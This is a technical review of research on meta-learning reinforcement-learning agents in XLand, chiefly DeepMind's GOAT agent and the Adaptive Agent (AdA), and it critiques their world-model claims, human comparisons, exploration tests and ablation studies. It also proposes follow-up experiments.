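If *k* is 2, the second alternative is more likely to succeed (62% against 38%), so a perfect agent moves right. If *k* is 3, the first is more likely to succeed (65% against 35%), so it moves left. The analyst raises *k* until the agent's first move changes. Here it changes at 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 30%. The analyst can thus infer the agent's probability from its choices without needing the agent to report it.

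Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The researchers also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model.

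The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the agent uses it to plan, so it cannot replace interventions like those on the Sokoban agents. Richens and colleagues also object that arguments from interventions could be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone edits its world model comes close to assuming that it has one. This objection is weaker for the Sokoban experiments, because the researchers specified in advance which route the agent should take, and the edits could have failed.

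The original proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. Several others still fail in XLand:

| Assumption | Situation in XLand | Does the 2026 proof remove it? |
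|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the whole state | Walls and the camera's view hide objects | Yes, if goals refer to the true state |
| The policy is deterministic | The policy assigns probabilities to actions | Yes, if δ is below one half |
| Every state can be reached from every other | An agent can get stuck in a chasm, and production rules can destroy objects for the rest of a trial | No |
| The agent can pursue goals with many ordered steps | Neither the GOAT agent's goals nor AdA's can specify an order | No |
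| The agent has unlimited time | Episodes and trials end, and training discounts later rewards | No |

XLand's goals refer to the true state, which makes hidden objects less of an obstacle to applying Cifuentes's result. For example, whether the opponent is holding the yellow sphere doesn't depend on whether the agent can see it. But Cifuentes's treatment of partial observation limits what the result means. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random until the required events have happened, so it might achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if the agent is penalised for taking longer.

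A more basic problem is that the theorem requires goals with ordered steps. The table that describes the GOAT agent's goal cannot express "first this, then that", so an analyst cannot give the agent such goals. The agent's success in XLand therefore does not prove that it has a world model in this sense, although it may have one.

### The experiment the XLand agents need

The three-cube puzzle would be a good setting for testing whether the GOAT agent acts on its representation of success, because the agent stopped moving the cubes once they satisfied its goal. An experiment could go as follows:

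1. Train a probe to read "the goal is satisfied" from the GOAT module's output, test it on new tasks and compare it with a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.
2. While the cubes are still in the wrong arrangement, replace the activations that the probe relies on with those from a moment of success, and see whether the agent stops.
3. Once the agent has solved the puzzle, make the opposite change and see whether it starts moving the cubes again.
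4. As controls, use activations from another moment with the same outcome, and random edits of the same size.
5. Repeat the test on copies saved during training, to see whether the effect appears when the agent learns to leave a finished arrangement alone.

The analyst would need to repeat the edit at every step, because the module recalculates its output each time. Editing the agent's value estimate separately would also be useful. Since a high estimate was not what made the agent stop, raising it might have no effect even if changing the representation of success did.

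A natural test for the MEDAL-ADR agent is to set its social neurons to their usual "expert present" values after the expert has left. If these neurons guide its behaviour, the agent should become less likely to continue the route alone. For AdA, an analyst could let the agent learn two tasks that look identical but have different hidden rules, then swap the contents of its memory between them. If the agent then acts on the other task's rule, the analyst could swap progressively smaller parts of the memory to find where the rule is stored. The language-model study suggests that this might be difficult, since editing a single layer may have no effect.

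DeepMind does not appear to have released the XLand simulator or the trained weights of any of the three agents. Outside researchers therefore cannot run these experiments, or even study the agents' choices, which would not require access to their activations. By contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues published their Sokoban network and code, and Mini and colleagues published their code and maze data. For now, anyone outside DeepMind who wants to test these ideas would have to train a new agent in a similar environment, and the results might not apply to the original agents.

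## How the Adaptive Agent's learning within a task was tested

Because AdA's weights are fixed, any reliable improvement from one trial to the next has to come from what it stored in memory. There is strong evidence that AdA improves this way, but how it chooses what to try is much less clear.

### Scoring the last trial

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer and colleagues distinguish zero-shot generalisation, which is how well AdA does on an unfamiliar task with only one trial, from few-shot adaptation, which is how much better it does with more. They ran separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and counted only the reward from each episode's last trial. Training episodes had between one and six trials, so the episodes of 8 and 13 were longer than any AdA had trained on.

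Some tasks offer far more reward than others, so the researchers divided AdA's reward by that of a reference agent:

score = AdA's reward in the last trial / reference agent's best last-trial reward

The reference agent was an earlier copy of AdA, trained on the test tasks themselves until it stopped improving. Its performance approximates what AdA could achieve with unlimited practice. If the reference agent's best reward on a task is 120 and AdA earns 90 in its last trial, AdA's score is 0.75. A score can exceed 1 because AdA sometimes does better than the reference agent.

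An agent that earns no reward for four trials and succeeds on the fifth gets the same score as one that succeeds on all five. The score therefore measures what AdA has learned by the end, but not how much reward it missed in earlier trials. AdA's training, however, counted the reward from every trial.

### Results on 1,000 unfamiliar tasks

The main test used 1,000 single-player tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, in worlds that AdA had not seen.

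| | With 1 trial | With 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score that AdA reaches on at least 80% of tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks with a single trial. With more trials it improved on over 80% of them, and the largest gain came from adding a second trial. Bauer and colleagues also trained an agent only on single-trial episodes, and AdA matched it on first attempts, so learning to adapt had not made AdA worse at tasks it could try only once.

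The researchers excluded a test task if its combination of goal and production rules was in the training set. Individual rules may still have been familiar, since XLand 2.0 builds them from four shapes, three colours and a few relations. AdA had to work out which rules applied in a given task, but few kinds of rule were probably new to it.

The scores also don't show what AdA remembered. Each trial starts from the same state except for the direction AdA faces, so AdA could improve just by remembering where the objects are. When all of a task's rules are visible, it may have little else to learn.

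Four of the hand-authored test tasks, called "Same Signature", address this problem. They have the same world, objects and goal, and each has three hidden rules, so AdA cannot tell them apart at the start. In one, bringing two objects of the same colour together creates the goal object. In another, AdA has to trigger all three rules, and in a third, two of the rules lead to dead ends. If AdA handles these tasks differently, it must be using what happened earlier in the episode, because a memory of the layout would be the same in all of them.

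Bauer and colleagues also trained a larger version of AdA for tasks in which two players share a goal. When it played with a copy of itself, it adapted on almost 90% of the held-out tasks. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The researchers conclude that the copies divide the work. But a partner that acts at random can set off dead-end rules or knock objects away, which could explain some of the gap. A partner that stood still would have been a fairer comparison.

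### The comparison with human players

The claim that AdA adapts on a "human timescale" is based on a comparison with 100 people on 30 hand-authored single-player tasks. Each person played every task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials, because they would have remembered it if they had played again. The researchers could wipe AdA's memory and rerun a task with a different number of trials. To spread out any benefit from earlier tasks, they gave each player the tasks in a different order and kept similar tasks apart. Technical problems cut short 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes, which left about 19 human results for each combination of task and number of trials.

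| | Human players | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in XLand 2.0 | 23 tasks | 100 billion training steps |
| Memory between test tasks | Kept | Wiped |
| Image size in pixels | 800 by 600 | 96 by 72 |
| Goal and visible rules | Unlimited reading time before each trial | Supplied as input at every step |

AdA acts 7.5 times per second, so 100 billion steps would take more than 400 years in real time. "Human timescale" therefore describes only how quickly AdA improves within an episode, not how long it took to acquire that ability.

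Both AdA and the human players scored higher when they had more trials. Some of the people, who played over a network connection, reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for this, Bauer and colleagues rescaled each group's scores by subtracting the group's lowest score and dividing by its highest. AdA's rescaled curve is above the human one, which they take as evidence that AdA improves at least as quickly as people do.

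This rescaling removes most of the information about how much each group improved. If one group's scores rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's from 0.5 to 0.7, both curves would run from 0 to 1. The rescaling also cannot fully correct for lag. A player might work out the hidden rule on the second trial but not manage to carry out the solution until the fourth, which would look like slow learning in the scores. The results show that AdA, like people, needs only a few trials to improve, but they are weak evidence that it learns faster than they do.

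AdA and the human players also struggled with different tasks. AdA could solve "Small Workstation, All Rules Visible", in which the player combines eight objects on top of a high plateau without knocking any of them off. The human players could not, probably because the task requires precise control. They could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one in which the player must use an object as a tool.

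### A hidden rule, trial by trial

One of the hand-authored tasks, "Wrong Pair Disappears", shows what the researchers call "hypothesis-driven exploration". The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. AdA can tell from its inputs only that two rules exist. One rule creates a black cube when two particular objects touch. The other makes two objects vanish when they touch, and one of these is also needed for the cube. The agent can see only a small part of the world at a time, and it cannot climb back up the world's drops.

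In the episode that Bauer and colleagues present, each trial lasts 20 seconds:

1. AdA explores and reaches a dead end, with no way left to make the cube. It scores 0.
2. The world resets. AdA combines the right pair, picks up the black cube and scores 13.
3. AdA collects the same objects more efficiently and scores 16.

The scores are raw rewards, which add up for as long as AdA holds the cube, so AdA can score higher by making the cube sooner. Across repeated runs, AdA's average reward in the last trial also rose with the number of trials, and with eight trials it came close to the reference agent's.

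The third trial is good evidence that AdA remembered its success. The second is harder to interpret. AdA was testing a hypothesis only if its failure changed what it tried next, and it might have tried a different pair by chance. The researchers report similar behaviour on many of the hand-authored tasks, but they note on the project's website that the recordings show "common behavioural patterns" and do not represent every episode.

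### Whether AdA learns from failures

Another hand-authored task, "3 Spheres Jumbled", is simple enough to show what learning from failures would look like. Picking up one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the 10-second trials leave time to reach only one sphere. Suppose that the agent tries exactly one sphere in each trial, has no initial preference and always returns to a sphere that has worked. Its chance of success then depends on what it remembers:

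| What the agent remembers | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Only the previous trial | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Only successes | 1/3 | 5/9 | 19/27 |
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An agent that remembers everything has a 1/3 chance of succeeding on the first trial. If it fails, it chooses between the two remaining spheres, so its chance of success on the second trial is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. By the third trial it has either found the right sphere or ruled out both of the others.

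An agent that remembers only successes chooses among all three spheres again after a failure. Its chance of success is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 on the second trial and 5/9 + (4/9 × 1/3) = 19/27, or about 70%, on the third.

Both agents improve, so a rising score does not show that AdA learns from its failures. The two are even harder to distinguish in longer episodes, because by the eighth trial the agent that remembers only successes is right 96% of the time. The third trial would be the best one for telling them apart. Bauer and colleagues ran every combination of task and number of trials 50 times, which would be enough to distinguish a 100% success rate from a 70% one.

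Their results for this task do not show whether AdA remembers everything or only its successes, because they plot average reward and not how often AdA succeeded. An agent that reaches the right sphere faster earns more reward, so the average can rise even if the success rate stays the same. The calculation also assumes that AdA has no favourite sphere. If AdA tends to go left and the correct sphere is on the left, it will do better than 1/3 on the first trial without having learned anything. A clearer test would move the correct sphere between episodes and count how often AdA returns to a sphere that has already failed. An agent that remembers everything would never do this, while one that remembers only successes would pick the same sphere again a third of the time after failing on the first trial.

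Some evidence suggests that AdA does not always learn from failure. According to the project's website, in "Object Permanence: Yellow Cube", the task with the goal on the right, AdA tends to explore only the left path for several trials, without earning any reward. An agent that ruled out paths after they failed would have gone right on the second trial. AdA may have recorded the failures and still followed a strong habit from training, or it may never have connected the lack of reward with the path it took.

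Other agents trained to adapt in context show similar behaviour. *METTA* (2026), which proposes a new kind of memory for such agents, compares the paths three agents took over repeated attempts at the same maze. Two earlier agents often followed much the same paths on their first, second, fifth and tenth attempts, both midway through training and at the end. The agent with the new memory explored more widely at first and later headed more directly for the goal. Comparing AdA's paths after failed trials in the same way would show how often it repeats its mistakes.

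### Learning from a demonstration

Bauer and colleagues also tested whether AdA could learn from another agent's success. In the first trial, an agent they had fine-tuned on the test tasks controlled AdA's avatar while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then took over for the remaining trials. It had never seen such demonstrations in training.

Across the 30 single-player tasks, AdA's median score was higher with a demonstration than without one, whatever the number of trials. It was still below the demonstrator's score, so AdA did not copy the solution perfectly. The demonstration made AdA worse on only one task.

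Demonstrations helped most when the solution was short. In "Same Signature: Match Colours", AdA normally tries several objects before it finds the right combination, but after a demonstration it triggered the correct rule straight away. When the solution needed three or more rules, AdA usually remembered only some of them and went back to exploring. It still managed one three-rule task, "Irreversible Production", in which the objects for the last step were close together. In "Small Workstation", AdA knocked objects out of place and ended up in situations the demonstration had not covered.

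AdA also gained nothing from demonstrations of long routes through a maze. The researchers suggest that the demonstrations were probably too long to fit in AdA's memory. This explanation is doubtful because a trial has at most 300 steps and each layer of AdA's memory stores 300 steps. The full route should therefore be in memory when AdA takes over, and the part it has yet to travel should stay there if AdA keeps pace with the demonstrator. AdA may have had the route in memory but been unable to follow it.

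The researchers then tried human demonstrations on six tasks. In "Object Permanence: Yellow Cube", AdA reliably went to the right after seeing one person do so, and it scored higher than the demonstrator. Seeing one successful trial corrected a habit that had persisted through several unsuccessful ones.

These experiments show that AdA's memory of a successful trial can change its behaviour, but AdA could be either copying the demonstrator's actions or working out which objects matter. A deliberately bad demonstration would help to distinguish these. Suppose the demonstrator picks up a wrong sphere in "3 Spheres Jumbled". On the next trial, an agent that copies the demonstrator would never succeed, one that ignores the demonstration would succeed a third of the time, and one that rules out the failed sphere would succeed half the time. The MEDAL-ADR agent kept copying bad demonstrations despite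 collecting penalties. AdA has much more experience of dead ends, but the researchers did not report giving it a deliberately bad demonstration.

### The tasks AdA could not solve

In "Spacer Tool", the player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting either object or touching it with the avatar's body destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Human players could do this, but AdA and the agent fine-tuned on the task could not. AdA still failed after watching a person solve it.

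Bauer and colleagues explain that XLand very rarely requires players to use one object to move another, and suggest that the task is too far from AdA's training. Ordinary exploration is also counterproductive, because the obvious things to try destroy the objects AdA needs. But AdA had just seen the solution in the demonstration, so difficulty in discovering it cannot be the whole explanation. AdA may not have recognised what mattered in the demonstration, or it may have lacked the skill to push one object with another.

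AdA also failed at "Transform to Transport", in which the player must turn a fragile object into something safe to carry, move it and then turn it back. A human demonstration did not help there either, nor did it make a difference in a navigation task in which the goal object is visible at the start but disappears from view along a winding route. The researchers conclude that demonstrations gave AdA no new abilities.

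### First trials in short and long episodes

AdA receives the number of trials remaining as an input, which should affect how it explores. Trying something unfamiliar may reduce its reward in the current trial, but what it learns can increase its reward in later trials, if any remain.

To test whether AdA adapts its behaviour to the number of trials, Bauer and colleagues compared its first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes on the 1,000 test tasks. If AdA gave up reward to explore when it had more trials, it should have scored lower on the first trial of the longer episodes. The scores were almost identical, and the researchers conclude that AdA does not use the number of trials to change its behaviour in any way that affects its score.

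They offer two explanations. The first is that AdA's behaviour might already be optimal for these tasks. In "Wrong Pair Disappears", for example, AdA gets no reward until it finds the right pair, so exploring is also its best chance of reward in the current trial. It therefore makes sense for AdA to act the same way whether it has one trial or eight.

Alternatively, the training process might have made AdA short-sighted. Training counted the reward from every trial but discounted later reward by 1% per step, including across trial boundaries. A typical 20-second trial has 150 steps, so reward one trial later counts for 22% as much. After the longest trials, which have 300 steps, it counts for 5%.

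In a hypothetical task, an agent has eight trials of 150 steps each and a reliable way to earn 5 units of reward per trial. It can also try an untested alternative, which has a 30% chance of giving 10 units in every trial and a 70% chance of always giving nothing. If the alternative fails, the agent can return to the reliable option.

| Strategy | Average reward in trial 1 | Average total over 8 trials | Total after discounting |
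|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the reliable option | 5 | 40 | 6.4 |
| Test the alternative first | 3 | 48.5 | 4.8 |

Testing the alternative gives more total reward over the whole episode than the reliable option, but less after discounting. This is true even with the shortest trials, which have 75 steps. An agent trained with this discount would therefore learn not to test the alternative, even if it could calculate the information's exact value.

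The discount may not be the only obstacle to exploration. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) argue that training on the total reward from all attempts can also discourage it. Early in training, an agent cannot yet make good use of what it discovers, so exploring only lowers its reward, and training suppresses exploration before the agent has learned to benefit from it. They demonstrated this with RL², the method on which AdA's training builds, in a task where the agent chose repeatedly among several options. One option always gave a reward of 0.5, while the others averaged zero but usually included a better one. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to choose only the guaranteed option and received a total reward of 50 over 100 choices. A method that trained exploration separately received about 128. When they lowered the guaranteed reward to zero, so that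 exploring no longer meant giving up reward, RL² did well.

Norman and Clune suggest that AdA may have the same difficulty, though they did not test it. They describe AdA as always maximising its reward in the current attempt, which goes further than the evidence. Equal scores show only that AdA earned no less on the first trial when it had more trials to come.

This result weakens the case for calling AdA's exploration "hypothesis-driven", if that means AdA tries things to learn something useful for later. The evidence that AdA remembers what happens and uses it is unaffected, because an agent could improve by remembering outcomes even if it only ever tried whatever seemed most likely to earn immediate reward.

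Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, showed that such agents can appear to explore deliberately. They trained a Transformer to choose repeatedly among three options with different chances of reward. Even when training gave it no credit for reward from later attempts, it tried various options at first and settled on one as evidence accumulated, and its performance hardly suffered. They suggest that its choices resembled Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best, so its choices vary more while it is uncertain. Ignoring later reward did more harm in a grid world that required longer sequences of actions. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, the agent scored 0.41 there without credit for later attempts and 0.67 with it.

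AdA could still explore for the sake of later trials, despite its equal first-trial scores. In "3 Spheres Jumbled", every sphere is an equally good choice at the start, so an agent could pick one to gain information without lowering its expected score. The comparison also used the distribution of scores across all 1,000 tasks, so gains on some tasks could have hidden losses on others.

A better test would use tasks like the hypothetical one, where gaining information means giving up a definite amount of reward, and would record which option AdA chooses first. If AdA tested the alternative more often when given eight trials than when given one, it would be exploring to improve its results in later trials. If it did not, researchers could retrain it with a weaker discount to see whether the discount was responsible.

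## What removing parts of the training and memory showed

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer and colleagues retrained AdA while varying its memory, the number of trials, the training tasks and the help it got from a teacher network. These ablations show which components helped agents learn under this training recipe, but not where an ability is located in the trained network. For example, agents did much worse without a curriculum, which selects the tasks an agent trains on, but the curriculum is not part of the trained network.

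The finished agent contains a memory, but retraining with a shorter one changes both what the agent can learn and what it can look up during testing. Testing a trained agent with and without memory separates these effects. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) includes such a test, in which memory alone did little for agents that had not learned to use it. When language-model agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning gained access to their earlier attempts, their success rate within three attempts rose from 44.1% to 47.9% in Sokoban and from 55.1% to 60.4% in Minesweeper, but fell from 75.2% to 74.0% in an online shopping task. Agents trained with meta-reinforcement learning reached 55.9%, 74.4% and 89.1% on the same tasks.

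### One run per condition

Bauer and colleagues warn against comparing scores between their experiments, because the setups differ:

| What they varied | Transformer parameters | Tasks in the pool | Teacher | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | 76 million in the whole network | 25 billion | None | 50 billion |
| Memory length | 23 million | 200 million | Yes | 25 billion |
| Trials per training episode | 23 million | 200 million | Yes | 50 billion |
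| Teacher | 23 or 265 million | One- and two-player tasks | With and without | 22 billion |
| Size of the task pool | 23 or 75 million | 200 million or 25 billion | Yes | 25 billion |

None of these agents is the single-player AdA that produced the main results. That agent has a Transformer with 169 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps.

The researchers trained only one agent per condition to save computing power. They justify this by pointing to five training runs of the 76-million-parameter agent, each from different random starting weights. The standard deviation of its median score was at most 0.04, and they report that the differences in their ablations are much larger than one standard deviation.

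The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.06, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance, while one of 0.2 could not. This assumes that every condition is as stable as the one they checked. A very large network without a teacher might train well on one attempt and badly on the next, which a single run cannot show.

### Recurrent memory and attention

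To compare types of memory, Bauer and colleagues trained three networks of equal size. The first used a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The second used a GRU that could also attend to 64 of its past states, one from every eighth step, so it could look back 512 steps. The third used Transformer-XL, the type of Transformer in AdA.

Transformer-XL did best, but the GRU with attention came close. The plain GRU did much worse on tasks that require adaptation, and the researchers conclude that recurrent networks cannot adapt in XLand 2.0.

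This conclusion is too strong, because the GRU may have failed for lack of a suitable training signal. AdA's training processed experience in segments of 80 steps, or about 11 seconds. If the GRU trained on the same segments, and corrections to its weights reached back only to the start of each one, training could not directly teach it to store something in one trial for use in the next. Attention makes this easier, because the network only has to learn to look up an old activation that is still available. The MEDAL-ADR agent's LSTM also kept a route in memory for several 900-step periods, although its task was simpler. The ablation therefore shows that attention made adaptation much easier to learn with this training recipe.

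### How far back AdA can look

Each of AdA's six layers stores its inputs from the last 300 steps. The inputs to the second layer are outputs of the first, which had already drawn on the 300 steps before them, and the same happens at every layer above. Information can therefore travel further back than any single layer can look:

effective memory length = stored steps × layers = 300 × 6 = 1,800 steps

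This is a theoretical maximum. AdA can directly access only 300 steps, the length of a single trial in the longest tasks.

Bauer and colleagues trained agents that stored 100, 300, 500 or 700 steps per layer, for effective memory lengths of 600 to 4,200 steps. A longer memory improved scores, especially with many trials and on the tasks where agents did worst. Scores on five-trial episodes kept rising up to an effective length of 4,200, even though five of the longest trials take only 1,500 steps and would fit within 1,800. They infer that the network can more easily use activations it attends to directly than information relayed through several layers. If so, AdA can use less memory in practice than its effective length suggests.

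Reward also fell sharply when Rentschler and Roberts shortened the context of their much smaller agents. But storing more steps is only one way to extend an agent's memory. *ReLIC* (2024) is a method for learning in context over 64,000 steps. It updates the policy more often, on progressively longer stretches of experience, and lets attention ignore uninformative steps.

Larger networks also did better, again mostly with many trials. The researchers gave every network six layers to keep the effective memory length the same. But the stored record of each step grew from 288 numbers per layer in the smallest network to 1,920 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from a more detailed memory.

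### Training with 6 or 24 trials

Agents trained on episodes of one to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. To extend the improvement, Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum number of trials per training episode to 24 and the effective memory length to 7,200 steps, separately and together.

A GRU summarised recent events at every step, and the Transformer stored only one in four of these summaries. This extended the memory to 1,200 steps while keeping the number of entries at 300. Adding the GRU without skipping any steps made little difference, so the GRU itself does not explain the results.

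| Maximum training trials | Effective memory | Result in later trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,800 steps | Baseline |
| 6 | 7,200 steps | No improvement |
| 24 | 1,800 steps | Much better |
| 24 | 7,200 steps | Best |

With both changes, agents kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes. The longer memory helped only agents trained on long episodes. Similarly, the language-model agents gained little from a memory they had not trained with.

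The reason the agents trained on six trials stopped improving is less clear. The researchers suggest that agents learn better strategies for exploring and refining a solution from longer episodes. Unfamiliar inputs may also have contributed. AdA receives the number of seconds until the final trial begins. In training with six trials of 40 seconds, this number never exceeds 200, but in an episode of 48 such trials it starts at 1,880. Capping this input at 200 in a trained agent would show whether the unfamiliar values were disrupting its behaviour.

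### Whether AdA uses more than the previous trial

Bauer and colleagues conclude from these results that AdA can adapt using knowledge accumulated over many trials, rather than relying only on a simple learned strategy that depends on the previous trial. The agents kept improving late in long episodes, and did so most when their memory covered more trials, which supports this conclusion.

But an agent that remembers only the previous trial can also improve for a long time. Suppose that one of 20 objects produces a reward, and the agent can try one object per trial. After a success, it always chooses the same object again. After a failure, it avoids every failed object it remembers and picks at random among the others. Its chance of success is:

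| What the agent remembers | Trial 1 | Trial 10 | Trial 20 | Trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 5% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the previous trial | 5% | 42% | 66% | 88% |

The second agent is still improving after 20 trials because its behaviour preserves what it has learned. Once it finds the right object, it uses that object in every later trial, so the previous trial always shows which object is right. An agent could refine a route the same way, by repeating its last attempt and correcting one mistake each time.

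The benefit of longer memory is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but it has another possible explanation. With a 300-step memory, an agent at step 250 of a 300-step trial can directly access only the last 50 steps of the previous trial, because the current trial fills the rest of its memory. With a 1,200-step memory, it can access the whole previous trial. Longer memory could therefore help even if the agent never uses anything older. This would not explain a benefit in tasks with 75-step trials, where a 300-step memory already covers several trials, so separate results for short and long trials would help test this explanation.

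A test of the trained network could settle the question. "3 Spheres Jumbled", the task in which only one of three spheres creates the goal object, would suit this well because its trials last just 75 steps:

1. A scripted player controls AdA's avatar and picks up a wrong sphere in the first trial.
2. In the second trial, it picks up the other wrong sphere.
3. AdA takes over in the third trial.

If AdA combines information from both trials, it should always choose the remaining sphere. If it rules out only the sphere from the second trial, it should be right half the time, and if it ignores both trials, it should be right a third of the time. Varying the correct sphere from episode to episode would prevent a preference for one position from being mistaken for memory.

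Researchers could then add trials in which the avatar stands still before AdA takes over. After four such trials, the demonstrations would be outside AdA's direct memory, and after 24 they would be beyond its effective memory of 1,800 steps. The gap between the demonstrations and AdA's turn should be the same throughout each test, since *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) shows that mixing short and long gaps can hide a failure of long-term memory.

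The same question could be tested in ordinary episodes. After AdA has played ten trials, an analyst would empty its memory, replay only its observations from the tenth, and compare its next trial with one played with the full memory. Both trials would need the same timing inputs. Deleting the older entries would not be enough, because the activations stored during the tenth trial may already contain information from earlier ones. The design in *METTA* would make this test easier because it stores a separate summary of each attempt, and an analyst could remove these summaries individually.

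Even a positive result would apply only to the agent tested. The researchers drew their conclusion from the 23-million-parameter agents trained on up to 24 trials, but the AdA they compared with people had trained on at most six.

### Choosing the training tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to learn much from. Bauer and colleagues compared uniform random sampling with two automatic curricula.

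No-op filtering tests each new task before training on it. AdA and a policy that does nothing each play ten single-trial episodes. The task passes if the inactive policy scores low, AdA has not already mastered the task, and AdA's scores vary and differ enough from the inactive policy's.

Prioritised level replay (PLR) instead keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA seems to have most left to learn. It scores each task by the average error in AdA's value estimates during the last trial:

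error at each step = | reward + discounted next value − current value |

A large error after several practice trials suggests that AdA has not yet mastered the task. A new task replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if its score is higher.

Both curricula did much better than uniform sampling, on first attempts and after several trials. They also moved from simpler tasks to harder ones as the agent improved, although neither selects directly for difficulty.

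PLR outperformed no-op filtering when agents had many trials. The researchers attribute this to its use of estimated regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. However, PLR also judges tasks by the last trial, whereas no-op filtering uses only single-trial episodes, so PLR may be better at finding tasks that remain difficult after practice. Consistent with this, PLR worked better with errors from the last trial than with those from the first trial or the average across trials. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that other kinds of curriculum might work just as well. The ablation supports selecting tasks by difficulty, but does not show that AdA needed either method.

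### Learning from a smaller teacher

For its first four billion training steps, AdA also learned from a smaller, already trained teacher network through a form of distillation. AdA chose its own actions, but an extra loss moved its action probabilities towards those the teacher would have given in the same situation.

A Transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when trained without a teacher, but clearly better when both had a 23-million-parameter teacher. The teacher had already trained for 22 billion steps, so agents with a teacher benefited from more total experience. To account for this, Bauer and colleagues ran another experiment in which the student and teacher were the same size and the teacher's steps counted towards the total. The student still did much better than an agent that trained for the same total number of steps without restarting. Repeating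 the process with a third agent brought a smaller gain.

The researchers speculate that networks learn poor representations early in training and that a new network trained with a teacher can avoid them. They did not compare the networks' activations, so this explanation is untested. An analyst could probe the large networks trained with and without a teacher for facts such as which production rule has just fired, to see whether their representations differ.

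One run at one size cannot establish Hoppmann and Scholz's conclusion that distillation is necessary for large models, particularly since Bauer and colleagues did very little tuning of the training settings. The large network might have caught up with a lower learning rate or more training.

The researchers also compared networks of different sizes trained with the same total computation. Performance peaked at around 57 million Transformer parameters. With that much computation, however, the largest network could train for only five billion steps, four billion of them with the teacher's help, so it had little time to improve on what it had learned from the teacher.

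### The size and variety of the task pool

Bauer and colleagues compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks (made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion (made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool did better, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks. The researchers suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool, learning its tasks too closely to do well on others.

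The agents cannot have memorised the smaller pool task by task. Each accepted task was played for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion training steps could include at most about 11 million tasks, or 6% of that pool. Repetition of worlds and games is a more likely cause. In one million tasks, each world would come up 250 times on average if there were 4,000 worlds, compared with 20 times if there were 50,000. Because the researchers increased the number of worlds and games together, their results do not show which mattered more.

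The researchers also replaced the varied worlds with an empty room, using 5,000 starting arrangements of objects to keep the number of tasks similar. In the empty room, performance declined once the Transformer exceeded 42 million parameters. In varied worlds, it continued to improve up to 75 million, the largest size tested. This suggests that larger networks need more complex tasks to be useful. But the agents in the empty room also had a different teacher, which came from a line of more than six generations of agents. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the teacher's effect from that of the simpler tasks.

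### Successive removals from the GOAT agent

The GOAT agent's ablations have a different problem, because Stooke and colleagues removed several components one after another. Their main experiment used agents similar to the third of the five generations, trained for 20 billion steps. They scored agents by the normalised reward at the 10th percentile of tasks, which reflects performance on tasks the agent finds difficult.

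In population-based training, several agents train in parallel, and weaker agents periodically copy the weights and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes to the settings. Replacing this first with eight agents that kept their settings fixed reduced the best agent's performance by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention architecture with a simpler network reduced it by about another 30%. Finally, removing dynamic task generation, which selects training tasks according to the agent's current ability, reduced it by about 65%.

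The three figures cannot all be percentages of the full agent's score, since they add up to 115%. If each applies to what remained after the previous removal, a starting score of 100 falls to 80, then 56, then about 20. But the researchers describe the last step as removing task generation "whilst keeping other aspects constant", which could mean they removed it from the full method, leaving a score of 35.

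Even if the baseline were clear, the figures would not measure each component's separate contribution. The 30% measures how much the goal-attention architecture helped agents trained without population-based training. Population-based training might have found better settings for the simpler network, reducing the drop to, say, 10%. Or the architecture might have mattered more with population-based training, if it needed well-tuned settings to be useful.

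The effects of population-based training and task generation are especially hard to separate because five of the seven settings that population-based training adjusted were thresholds for accepting training tasks. Part of the 20% loss may therefore come from poorer task selection, which would normally count as an effect of task generation. Measuring each component's contribution properly would require training agents with all eight combinations of the three components, but this experiment covered only four.

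Stooke and colleagues also removed components one by one from the earliest agents. With the full method, agents earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Performance fell substantially as they removed task generation and then the two parts of self reward-play, which rewards agents for satisfying and then undoing a goal. With all of these gone, the agent learned nothing useful. Self reward-play may have been essential at this stage, or only essential because the agents no longer had suitable tasks to learn from.

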